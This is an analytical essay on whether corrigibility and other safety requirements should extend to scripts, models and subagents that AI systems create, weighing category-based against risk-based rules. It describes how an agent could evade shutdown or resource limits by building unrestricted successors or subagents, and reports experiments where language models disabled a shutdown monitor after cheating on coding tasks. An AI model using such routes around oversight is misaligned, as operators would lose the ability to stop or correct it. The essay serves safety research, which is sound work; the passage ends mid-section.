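# Category-based and risk-based criteria for extending AI safety requirements to the things AI systems create

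## What it means for safety requirements to extend to an AI system's creations

AI systems write scripts, set up scheduled jobs, publish software packages, train models and start other AI agents. A *created artifact* is anything an AI system makes that continues to have effects afterwards. Developers and governments already place safety requirements on AI systems, such as accepting shutdown or not deceiving the people they work for. An *inheritance requirement* is a rule that a created artifact must meet some or all of the safety requirements that apply to the system that made it.

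Safety requirements can hardly apply to everything an AI system creates. A script that renames files, for example, has nobody to deceive and stops when the computer is shut down. Any proposal to extend the requirements therefore has to specify which creations they cover, and proposals differ mainly in the criteria they use. Some list kinds of artifact, usually including models and agents but not scripts. Others use criteria based on what the particular artifact can do, how independently it acts and how much harm it could cause.

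### The gap

The case for an inheritance requirement is easiest to see with shutdown. *Corrigibility* is the property of not resisting correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Suppose an AI system passes every test of corrigibility and stops when its operators press the shutdown button, but an hour earlier it built a replacement without a shutdown button and handed over the rest of its task. The system has met its requirement as written, but its operators are no better off than if it had refused to stop. Hudson (2025) remarks in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable one that is not corrigible.

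The replacement in this story is a *successor*, a system built to replace the one that built it. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of its task. Successors and subagents can also create agents, so fixing only the first generation would leave the same gap in the next. The requirement is therefore *recursive corrigibility*, which is corrigibility that also holds for every agent the system creates, every agent those create, and so on.

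The demand that safety requirements extend to an AI system's creations goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. They asked that a corrigible system tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. They took the last condition to mean that the system may create new agents only if those are corrigible too. Similarly, the fourth of the five conditions in their formal model is that an agent should have reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. Nayebi (2026), a machine ethics workshop paper, still starts from those five conditions.

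One might hope that an agent which accepts its own shutdown would pass the habit on without anyone asking. Soares and colleagues showed that this can fail even in a design made specifically to produce good shutdown behaviour. The design, called utility indifference, gives the agent one score, N, for its ordinary work and another, S, for shutting down properly once someone presses the button. If the agent expected to do better in one case than in the other, it would have a reason to cause the press or to prevent it. The designers therefore add a correction to the shutdown score:

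f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

E is the expected value given the action the agent is considering. With f added, the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and it equals the expected value of N.

Suppose the agent begins a construction project in which software it writes will control all the heavy machinery. With a little extra work, it could make the software stop the machines safely on the shutdown signal. Leaving this out lowers S, perhaps enormously. But f subtracts the expected S, so f rises by exactly the amount lost, and the agent's total does not fall. The agent therefore skips the extra work, even if the work is very small. When someone presses the button, the agent will shut itself down as designed but leave the machines running.

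The proof shows that one design fails, and it assumes an idealised agent that maximises its score exactly. A variant by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs. Later work has produced formal designs in which an agent's creations stay corrigible. The example still shows that accepting shutdown and building things that accept shutdown are separate properties, and that a designer can achieve the first without the second.

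In the founding paper, Soares and colleagues state the condition for new *agents*, but their example is control software for diggers and cranes. Few people would call that software an agent, so this narrower wording of their requirement doesn't cover it. They also don't say how much effort an agent should put into passing on its shutdown behaviour. They only rule out "at all costs", because an agent under that instruction might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A criterion for inheritance therefore has to specify which artifacts the requirement covers and how much effort an agent should make to pass it on.

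Armstrong's short 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard* generalised the worry beyond shutdown to other restrictions that cover an agent but not the subagents it creates. An agent told to achieve a goal using a limited number of computer cycles can comply by using them to build a subagent that pursues the goal without that limit. It can get around a limit on energy in the same way. An agent told to settle for a good-enough result can reach one by creating another agent that maximises. A question-answering system confined to a sealed computer can stay inside while arranging for an unconfined copy of itself.

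Armstrong offers no experiments to show how often this would happen, and his argument assumes a system that is capable enough to make useful subagents and tends to search for the easiest route to its goal. A commenter on the post objected that people are powerful minds and still find it very hard to make subagents that follow their wishes. The reply was that people would be much better at it if they could copy their brains and modify the copies, and software is much closer to being able to do that.

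Subagents also undermine some restrictions more than others. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) collects Armstrong's later results on impact penalties, which penalize an agent for gaining or losing power over its surroundings. A subagent badly undermines a requirement that the agent never have some ability, because the subagent can have it instead, but a requirement to preserve an ability still holds. This distinction is useful but not very reassuring, since most of the limits people want to place on AI systems are of the first kind.

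### From a one-line script to a successor

The things an AI system creates range from a single line of code that deletes temporary files to a full successor. Scheduled jobs, software packages that strangers install, trained models, and subagents fall between them, in that order. A system can train a model from scratch, *fine-tune* an existing one (train it further on new data or rewards), or *distill* one model into another (train the second on the first's outputs so that it acquires some of the first's abilities).

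An artifact can fit more than one step in this order, or move from one to another. A thirty-line script can send a question to a large language model, run the commands that come back and repeat until the job is done. The file is an ordinary script, but when it runs it does what an agent does. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. If the program runs it in a loop with access to a command line, the model becomes an agent, though none of its numbers change. Making a subagent may take even less work, and it involves no training. In his guide to coding agents, the programmer Simon Willison describes how a parent agent writes a prompt, starts a subagent and waits a few seconds for its report. He notes that some of these tools let the user give a subagent its own instructions and tools, so that one reviews code and another runs tests.

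Hudson's method needs a list of the actions that create agents. Hudson leaves a full definition for later and suggests, for now, counting only actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This would cover a successor trained from scratch, but not a thirty-line script or a subagent that consists of a prompt.

Armstrong doubted that anyone could define a subagent at all. In a 2015 post, he asked whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. His best candidate definition was "reactive intelligences with planning abilities", but he saw that an AI working under this definition would build things that avoid being reactive in whatever sense the definition used. In a follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) tried a graded measure instead. In his example, an AI must recover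 a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors. The AI will be asleep when a loudspeaker announces the right door, but it can send a simple robot. If the robot picks a door at random, it succeeds 1 percent of the time, and if it can listen to the announcement, it always succeeds. The difference roughly measures how much information the robot processes. Adding a human guard whom the robot must talk its way past would extend the scale upwards.

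Armstrong thought the measure would probably fail on its own, and one of his own variations suggests that this is because how clever an artifact is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. In that variation, a robot with a neutron bomb doesn't need to talk to the guard or even look for him, so it processes the least information of all but does the most damage.

A more radical view is that it is a mistake to look for an edge at all. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat making a tool, making a successor and learning over time as versions of one problem of delegation. They argue that such an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals stable. They add that an agent can produce subagents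 by accident, since a search through a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that itself plans and optimises. If that is right, an inheritance requirement could apply to something a system does not know it has made. Even if these cases are one problem in theory, companies still have to draw a line in practice, because they cannot review every temporary file as if it were a successor.

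### Category rules and risk rules

A *category rule* applies the inheritance requirement to listed kinds of artifact, regardless of what the particular artifact can do. For example, "Every model the system trains must accept shutdown" is a category rule, and it covers even a model that sorts holiday photographs. A *risk rule* applies the requirement according to an artifact's measured or estimated capability, autonomy or potential impact. A *combined rule* uses an artifact's kind to decide whether it needs examination and its risk to decide what that examination requires, or the reverse.

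*Hazard* is the capacity to cause harm. *Risk* also takes into account how likely and how large the harm would be, given exposure and use. A script that can erase a database is equally hazardous on a test machine full of dummy records and on a hospital's live system, but the risk is much greater on the hospital's system. Some rules described as risk-based measure only hazard, which complicates the contrast between category-based and risk-based rules. For example, a test score for hacking skill measures what a model could do, but not who will run it, where, or with what permissions.

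Both category-based and risk-based rules can produce *false positives*, which are harmless artifacts that the rule covers, and *false negatives*, which are dangerous artifacts that it misses. Lengthening a list of categories or lowering a risk threshold generally reduces false negatives but adds false positives. Counting these errors requires some measure of danger, and this slightly favours risk-based rules in any comparison, since danger is also what those rules try to identify.

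Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, which is a related distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, and a standard as one whose content a court or official fixes afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work to use, both for people wondering what is allowed and for officials judging their actions later. When people can easily find out what a rule means for a planned act, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content nobody has yet fixed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), an encyclopedia entry, separates this question of timing from the question of how finely a law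 distinguishes between kinds of behaviour.

The distinction between category rules and risk rules does not match Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. A risk rule that sets a numerical capability threshold is a rule in Kaplow's sense. So is a threshold on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which several laws use. A category can be as vague as any standard if it depends on an undefined word such as "agent".

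| | Content fixed beforehand | Content supplied case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Category rule | Every neural network the system trains | Every "agent", where a reviewer decides what counts as one |
| Risk rule | Every model above a stated amount of training compute | Every artifact that could cause serious harm |

Some of the advantages that people claim for categories, such as predictability, belong to rules in general (the left-hand column), and a risk rule with a fixed number shares them. Timing also matters more here than in most areas of law, because a standard that gets its content after the act is of limited use against an artifact that has copied itself elsewhere by then.

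### Who has to apply the criterion

The AI system may have to apply the criterion itself, in the middle of a task and before it makes anything. It knows more than anyone else about what it is about to build, but it may make hundreds of artifacts in a day, and the requirement is partly meant to ensure that the system is reliable. Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties to an agent's goals, including one for constructing new agents without shutdown buttons, and found the approach unsatisfactory. They argued that if an agent is penalized for deception but still has a motive to deceive, it has a reason to look for methods outside the definition of deception. A penalty that depends on the definition of "agent" would presumably have the same effect.

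The developer can apply the criterion through training, permissions and software that inspects what the system produces. It can see logs and run tests, but for most small artifacts it will want an automated check. A regulator usually gets involved later and works from documents, so it needs a criterion that an outsider can verify and a company cannot easily dispute. A test that suits one party may be useless to another. For example, an AI system can sensibly ask itself whether its operators would find something hard to stop, but that question would be a poor basis for a regulator to impose a fine.

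### Five artifacts

Definitions like this are easier to judge with examples. Suppose an AI system working for a mid-sized company makes the following things.

- A script that runs every night and adds the date to the names of files in one folder. It has no network access.
- A scheduled script with administrator credentials that checks the company's machines every few minutes and restarts any that have stopped. It contains no model and learns nothing. It cannot tell a machine that crashed from one that somebody switched off.
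- A small spam classifier, trained on a few thousand labelled messages. It takes in an email and puts out one number, the estimated probability that the email is spam.
- A language model distilled from the AI system's own outputs. The system wrote a large set of questions and answers and trained a smaller model to imitate the answers. The result is a file that anyone with access can copy, and it will attempt a reply to almost any request. It has no tools.
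- A subagent with a command line and a two-hour task, which is to find out why a piece of software has become slow and to repair it. It runs on the same model as its parent and stops when it reports back. In the meantime it can write scripts, install packages and, unless somebody has blocked this, start subagents of its own.

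## The case for rules that name kinds of artifact

A company could write a one-sentence category rule for the five artifacts: every model the system trains and every agent it starts must meet the safety requirements, but scripts need not. The rule would cover the spam classifier, the distilled language model and the subagent, but not the renaming script or the script that restarts stopped machines. Two of these results look wrong. The rule would cover the classifier, which outputs a number and could hardly resist human control, but exempt the restart script, which would switch a machine back on minutes after an operator had shut it down. Defenders of category rules have to explain why a company should keep a rule that it can see giving wrong results.

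### Why follow a rule where it misfires

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation, meaning that people keep applying it even where it fails to serve its purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. The ban keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog but does nothing about a screaming child. If the staff let the quiet dog in because it won't bother anyone, they are applying the reason for the ban instead of the ban itself, and the owner could simply have told them to keep out nuisances. A rule therefore makes a difference only if people follow it in some cases where it gives the wrong answer.

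For Schauer, the case for a rule depends on who will apply it. A perfect judge with unlimited time would do best by applying the reason behind the rule directly to each case. Real judges are hurried, biased or badly informed, so the mistakes built into the rule should be compared with the mistakes these judges would make without it. He also treats rules as a way of allocating power, because they let whoever writes the rule make the decision instead of whoever applies it.

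This argument suits AI systems unusually well. When a system has to decide which of its creations need safety requirements, it relies on the same judgement that those requirements are partly meant to guard against. A system with a subtly wrong goal may well rate its own replacement as harmless, but a rule that covers every trained model applies whatever the rating. Schauer allows especially strong reasons to override a rule. That is sensible for people, but an AI system that is allowed to decide when the reasons are strong enough regains most of the discretion the rule took away.

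A company can also apply a category rule before the artifact runs, without forecasting what it will do. Training a model or starting a subagent usually means calling a particular tool, and ordinary software can block the call or hold it until somebody approves. A forecast would be very hard to make for the distilled language model, because it has no tools when the system makes it, and the harm it can do later depends on who copies the file and what they connect it to. The one-sentence rule covers it regardless, because it is a trained model.

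The rule also holds two teams that distill the same model to the same requirement, even if one has a testing laboratory and the other has a single part-time engineer. An outsider can check whether a company followed the rule by looking at what it built, without reconstructing anyone's estimate of the danger.

### OpenAI's rule for subagents

OpenAI already uses a rule of this type in its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of October 27, 2025 lists "spawning sub-agents" and "self-modification" as high-risk activities, alongside hacking, deception and acquiring resources. Models may not do any of these things unless the instructions that apply to them explicitly authorise it.

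The rule belongs to a section on what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy. Before a long task, the model and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Every scope must include a timer, and when it runs out, the model takes no further action until someone confirms a new scope. If the model delegates work, it must ensure that its subagents, and their subagents, keep to the same scope and respect any later change, including a request to stop work. This recursive inheritance requirement covers limits on spending and access as well as shutdown.

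Under the rule, the parent needs authorisation to start the subagent that is repairing slow software. The subagent may use only what the parent was allowed to use, and if the user cancels the job after twenty minutes, the subagent and any helpers it has started must stop. OpenAI suggests recording scopes in a fixed format, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce them. A platform could then prevent unauthorised subagents by omitting the tool that starts them from the permitted list.

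OpenAI leaves little room for a model to reason its way to an exception. A model must keep to the agreed scope even when going beyond it appears to be in the user's best interest, though it can ask for a wider one. The section has the highest level of authority in the document, so no user or developer can override it as a whole, although they can give the authorisation it requires. Elsewhere, OpenAI instructs models not to let moral or logical arguments in lower-ranking messages, including their own earlier ones, change how they interpret a higher-ranking rule. A model with an excellent argument for starting an unapproved subagent still doesn't have permission to start it, but it can present the argument to the user, who can refuse.

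One weakness, however, is that OpenAI also tells models to respect both the spirit and the letter of their instructions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, the blogger thezvi accepted that the system can't work well without this, but warned of its implications once models are capable enough and under enough "logical pressure". For instance, a model could reason that a helper which runs for three seconds isn't a subagent in the sense OpenAI had in mind. Naming a kind limits such arguments to what belongs to that kind, but a word as loose as "agent" still leaves a lot to argue about.

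The list isn't a pure category rule either, because OpenAI gives its items as examples of high-risk activities. Nobody has to estimate how dangerous a particular subagent would be. But training a new model is not among the examples, so someone would have to judge whether it counts as high-risk. Writing a restart script isn't listed either. While writing one, a model still has general duties to stay within scope, limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to undo, but no comparable requirements apply to the finished script.

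OpenAI's later post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for explicit rules on the grounds that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Specific guidance helps even a model that could find the right behaviour with enough research, because it makes the model more predictable and more consistent across similar requests. Publishing the rules also means that any change to them has to be explicit. The company expects ambiguity to cause more serious problems as models grow more capable and act more on their own. It also concedes that rules will never capture everything that matters, and that the reliability of autonomous systems will increasingly depend on dispositions such as avoiding bad surprises.

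These are a developer's reasons for its own practice, and the post does not compare models that have such rules with models that don't. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and says its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The document is therefore good evidence that a developer found a category rule for subagents worth writing, but it doesn't show how often models obey it. OpenAI has since updated the document, on August 18, 2026. None of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns subagents, though the notes also mention a few small changes without details.

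### A guarantee that depends on a list

The August 2026 revision of Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* includes a mathematical version of a category rule for created agents. The rule extends the paper's basic method, which turns almost any goal into a corrigible one.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in situation s. Rewards further in the future count for less. Hudson splits every action into two versions. One version, a₀, refuses any change of goal that people request while the agent is acting, and the other, a₁, accepts it. Refusing costs nothing. The agent then receives a new reward as soon as it chooses:

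R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ

Both versions earn what the action would be worth if the agent refused all changes, and accepting earns a small bonus, δ. The agent optimizes only for this immediate reward.

Hudson illustrates the method with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button away from the direct path disables such requests. Under the original goal, the agent does best by walking straight ahead and refusing to shut down. If it cannot refuse, the detour to the button becomes worthwhile. Under the new reward, the detour only wastes time, because the reward is calculated as if the agent could refuse without penalty. The bonus then makes accepting a request better than refusing it, so the agent walks straight ahead and shuts down if asked.

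An agent that accepts correction may still gain from a helper that nobody can interrupt, so created agents need a further provision. In section 3.3, Hudson first gives the agent the option of refusing changes to all its descendants as well as to itself. Hudson again bases the calculation on the agent refusing, so the possibility that somebody will correct a helper no longer counts against building a corrigible one. This removes a reason to avoid corrigible helpers but gives the agent no reason to prefer them, and an incorrigible helper might still need fewer resources or be more capable.

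The second step is therefore a penalty, and it requires a list. Hudson assumes a known set of actions, written A_NRC, which contains every action that creates an agent that is not recursively corrigible. The penalised goal subtracts an amount δ_P from those actions only:

R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ_P if a is in A_NRC

R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

δ_P must be larger than the span of Q, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values. No listed action can be worth more than the highest value to begin with. Once the agent subtracts more than the span, even the best listed action is worth less than the worst unlisted one. The agent will therefore never choose a listed action while it has any alternative. Hudson then applies the basic transformation to this penalised goal.

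Theorem 3.6 covers what Hudson calls basic goals, which place no value on the agent's having one goal rather than another. The first part of the theorem is that the final goal is recursively corrigible. The proof is short. The penalty removes any incentive to take an action in A_NRC, the basic transformation leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, and by assumption every action that creates the wrong sort of agent is in A_NRC. The second part is that the transformation does not reduce performance up to the first request for a change. This part also assumes that an action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent holds.

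An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the list. Suppose the system has to keep the company's machines running. It can train a network on an incorrigible goal, worth 10 under the original goal; train a network on a corrigible goal, worth 8; or write the autonomous restart script, worth 9.5. These values span 2, so a penalty of 3 is large enough.

| Option | Original value | Value if the script is unlisted | Value if the script is listed |
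|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrigible network | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Corrigible network | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Restart script | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| What the system builds | Incorrigible network | Restart script | Corrigible network |

If the script is not on the list, the penalty deters the system from building the incorrigible network, but the system builds the script instead. Raising the penalty δ_P to 3,000 would not help, because it would lower the incorrigible network's value to −2,990 and leave the script's at 9.5. If the script is on the list, the system builds the corrigible network. The theorem holds for any set of actions the designer lists, but its guarantee depends on what the designer includes.

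With the complete list, the company gets an artifact worth 8 under the original goal when one worth 10 was available. This isn't a "performance penalty" in the theorem's sense, because Hudson measures performance by the penalised goal. The penalty is also large enough to work as a ban, so if a cautious designer listed every script, the system would avoid writing even the renaming script whenever it could do anything else.

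Hudson's approximation of the list counts only actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The two scripts and the subagent involve no training, so they fall outside it. The spam classifier is a trained network, but Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if protecting it from requested changes would never alter which actions are best. The best estimate for an email is the same whether or not someone will retrain the classifier next week, so its goal is presumably corrigible. The same seems true of the distilled model, which learns to imitate one answer at a time. On this reading, the approximation covers none of the five artifacts. It corrects the one-sentence rule's mistake about the classifier but still misses the restart script.

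Hudson offers the approximation as a stopgap within a simplified model, but it fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Hudson rejects penalising each way the agent could block a request for its own shutdown, because people can't list them all and an AI may notice some that they missed. The same is true of ways to make an agent. Some formal designs, such as Koen Holtman's, don't need a list of this kind.

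The recursive version is also supported only by a proof so far. Hudson's experiments test the basic transformation, and none of them tested whether an agent would build another agent. In a small simulated grid, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in about 90 percent of runs, which is close to the maximum because the request arrived only 90 percent of the time. Agents trained in four other ways accepted in fewer than 10 percent of runs. In another test, three language models could disable a monitor that would otherwise shut them down for cheating on coding tasks. They disabled it in 73 percent of runs when their goal was simply to pass the tests, and in 1 percent when the prompt gave them the transformed goal.

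### Building inheritance into the act of creation

A designer can also make inheritance part of the action that creates an agent, so that the system never has to choose between a corrigible helper and an incorrigible one. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) does this with an action called *spawn*, which starts a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. This category is wider than Hudson's approximation and covers the subagent that repairs slow software.

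The agent scores its behaviour on five things, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The designer sets the weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. Nayebi's Theorem 3 then concerns an agent that works for a fixed number of rounds, T. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step:

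probability of failure ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in the learned scores with the errors in the agent's planning. C gets smaller as the designer widens the safety margins. γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that determines how much less the agent values each later round. If learning and planning are perfect, ε is zero and the agent never fails. The sum in brackets grows very fast with the number of rounds. For γ = 1/2, it is 1,023 after ten rounds and over a million after twenty. Since no probability can exceed 1, an upper limit above 1 is uninformative, so over a long task the guarantee is useful only if the errors are extremely small. The theorem also requires safety margins that are wide compared with everything the agent could gain or lose later, and Nayebi notes that this may mean capping the rewards.

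Nayebi makes the corrigibility of spawned agents part of the definitions, so the theorem does not prove it. An agent counts as corrigible over many rounds only if every agent it spawns meets the same safety conditions, and for the theorem Nayebi defines the spawn action so that each new agent receives its parent's five-part score. The formula includes only the original agent's failures. The theorem therefore shows that the original agent behaves safely within the stated limit when the designer has arranged for its descendants to inherit its values.

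That arrangement could realistically be built. Software that starts subagents could attach the parent's rules every time, without giving the parent a choice. But spawn is only one of several actions, and Nayebi's other examples include *write*. A system that writes the restart script to a disk and leaves the machine's scheduler to run it has created something with lasting effects without using spawn. Nayebi's agent would still wait for a person to approve the write action, so the script would run only if that person approved it without realising what it would do.

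Nayebi has a further reason for settling these matters at creation. No general procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility (Proposition 4). The proof uses the *halting problem*, the result that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that does something forbidden only if that program stops. A procedure that could always determine whether such an agent will misbehave could also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

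This result gives category rules some support, since a company cannot assume that a good enough inspection will show whether any given artifact is safe. But the result concerns all possible agents over unlimited time, so some artifacts can still be checked. A programmer can check the renaming script in a minute, and Nayebi shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible by running it repeatedly in simulation. Restricting agents to a class that people can fully check is one way around the impossibility, but Nayebi doubts that people would accept the restriction and relies instead on statistical guarantees and layers of detection. The result supports building requirements in from the start more than it supports choosing a list of categories over a test of risk.

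### When a company can amend the list in time

Lists of artifact kinds become outdated, but their writers can amend them. A list written when making an AI system always meant training it would probably have included trained models and omitted a subagent that consists of a prompt. OpenAI gives new capabilities and products as some of the usual reasons for revising its Model Spec, and it has added rules for autonomous agents this way. Amendments can also shorten a list. Earlier versions of the Model Spec told models to show their working on difficult calculations, which OpenAI says its current models do without being told.

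This reply works for the restart script. The first operator who sees a machine switch itself back on will look for the cause, find the script and delete it. The company then adds scripts that can start machines to its list, which covers the system's next attempt. A list doesn't have to be complete on its first day when, as here, the damage from a gap is small, somebody notices it, and the company corrects the list before it can happen many times.

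The reply fails when one of the conditions is missing. If someone has copied the distilled model out of the company, adding such models to the list won't recover it. If nobody notices the harm an unlisted artifact causes, nobody learns that the list needs amending. A system that does better with unlisted kinds of artifact may also shift towards them, so each amendment leads to another gap. Changing the text doesn't immediately change the models either, and OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind its updates.

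Hudson's framework makes amending the list easier in one respect. Adding an action to the list changes the agent's goal, and a corrigible agent accepts changes to its goal, as do its descendants if they are recursively corrigible. The restart script is not recursively corrigible, so it will keep restarting machines under the new list until somebody finds and deletes it.

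## The case for rules that measure capability, autonomy and impact

The basic argument for risk rules is that harm comes from what an artifact does, so the criterion should measure that. If a machine starts running again after an operator shuts it down, the damage is the same whether a script, a trained model or a subagent restarted it. A criterion based on what artifacts do should also outlast changes in technique. A company that tests whether an artifact can undo a shutdown can keep using that test when somebody invents a new way of making agents, whereas a company with a list of categories has to notice the invention and amend the list.

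A risk rule would probably correct both mistakes that the one-sentence category rule makes on the five artifacts, by covering the restart script and exempting the spam classifier. It would treat the distilled model differently depending on who could copy it and what they could connect it to. All of this assumes that someone can measure capability, autonomy and impact reliably.

### Schuett's test for a legal definition

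Lawmakers faced a similar choice when they began to regulate AI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that they should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define what a regulation covers. He sets six requirements for a good legal definition:

- It does not cover cases that need no regulation.
- It does not leave out cases that do.
- It is precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it.
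- People without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, understand and apply it.
- Applying it takes little effort and only information that people typically have.
- It can accommodate technical progress.

Existing definitions of AI clearly pass only the last of these. Defining AI as systems that achieve goals in the world includes programs that play games, which hardly need regulating, and excludes a self-driving car that fails at its goal because it cannot reliably identify pedestrians. Many other definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is a disputed concept. Schuett argues that "AI" is nearly as vague as a term can be, and that leaving the definition to judges, who deal with imprecise words all the time, only changes who has to solve the problem.

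The European Union's experience gives him some support. The European Commission has since published guidelines on what counts as an "AI system" under the EU's AI Act. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), the guidelines seem to exclude software that follows basic rules but include software that follows complex ones, even if people wrote all the rules, and the reasoning is unclear. It is similarly unclear what counts as an "agent".

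Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risks they want to reduce and define the main causes of those risks. He sorts the causes into technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). His examples of capabilities include manipulating the physical environment, making decisions without human involvement, and making decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A virtual assistant that can buy things may have the last of these capabilities, but one that only reminds its owner of birthdays does not. Schuett considers definitions of capabilities precise, understandable, practical and flexible.

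However, Schuett finds that these elements still cover both too much and too little when used alone. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but they pose very different risks. He therefore recommends combining elements, as in a regulation for police facial recognition systems built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Supervised learning is a technique, so his "risk-based" definition is partly a category rule in the sense used here. He acknowledges that his ratings of existing AI definitions are subjective. His argument against broad labels such as "AI" is strong, but it doesn't show that lawmakers can do without categories altogether.

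For very advanced systems, Schuett expects the emphasis to shift to capabilities, because nobody knows which technique will produce such systems. He suggests recursive self-improvement as one such capability and defines it as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. A company could similarly test whether a created artifact can build or improve other AI systems, whatever the artifact is made of.

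### Measuring autonomy, capability and impact

Some capabilities are easy to check. For example, anyone who can read the restart script's permissions can see that it can start machines. Other capabilities, such as skill at hacking, need tests, which are less reliable than reading permissions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, defined by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and work with the agent. At the third, the user is a *consultant*, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences while taking the lead itself. At the fourth, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs consent. At the highest level, the user is an *observer*,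 who can watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency but does not otherwise take part.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. The same model can run at the lowest level of autonomy in one product and the highest in another, so the level has to be assigned to the artifact as configured. The subagent repairing slow software would be at the fourth level if it had to ask before installing a package, and at the fifth if it could install any package without asking.

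Autonomy alone says little about danger. The renaming script runs every night without asking anyone, and nobody needs to worry about it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore describe an agent along four dimensions. *Autonomy* is how far it can act without outside direction, and *efficacy* is how much it can affect its environment. *Goal complexity* concerns how complicated the goals are that it can pursue, and *generality* how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They designed these dimensions for AI agents, but the same questions make sense for simpler artifacts. A rough profile of the five might look like this:

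| Artifact | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming script | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Restart script | High | High | Very low | Very low |
| Spam classifier | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Distilled model without tools | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Repair subagent | High | High | High | Moderate |

Measuring efficacy distinguishes the two scripts, whereas a rule that exempts all scripts treats them the same. The profile also shows that giving the distilled model a command line would raise its autonomy and efficacy but not its generality. To turn these profiles into a rule, somebody still has to decide whether high efficacy with a very simple goal calls for more safeguards than high generality with no tools.

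Risk assessors usually estimate impact by multiplying likelihood by severity. For an artifact that exists in several copies:

expected harm = N × p × S

N is the number of copies, p is the probability that any one copy causes harm over some period, and S is the severity of that harm. Access limits S, since a script that can open only one folder can ruin only that folder. S also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Replacing a deleted file takes a few minutes if there is a backup and perhaps a year's work if there isn't.

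The expected number of failures doesn't show how likely many copies of a model are to fail together. If each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year, the expected number of failures is one. The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is practically zero if they fail independently. But if they share a flaw that the same event would trigger in every copy, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail at once, and the expected number is still one. Copies of a model have the same flaws, so a rule meant to prevent very large harms needs to account for the chance of simultaneous failures as well as the average.

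Likelihood is the hardest part to estimate, especially for the risks that corrigibility is meant to address. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) discusses why numerical risk models work better for cyberattacks than for losing control of an AI system. Cyberattack analysts have a standard way to break an attack into steps and decades of records from which to estimate each probability. Loss of control has no established list of steps, no catastrophic case on record, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. A company could leave likelihood out and judge artifacts by their access, reversibility and number of copies. It would then be measuring hazard, which is easier to check but covers more artifacts that would never have done any harm.

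### Canada's scoring system

Canada's federal government has had a rule of this sort for several years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that federal departments use to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to such a decision. An administrative decision is one that affects legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

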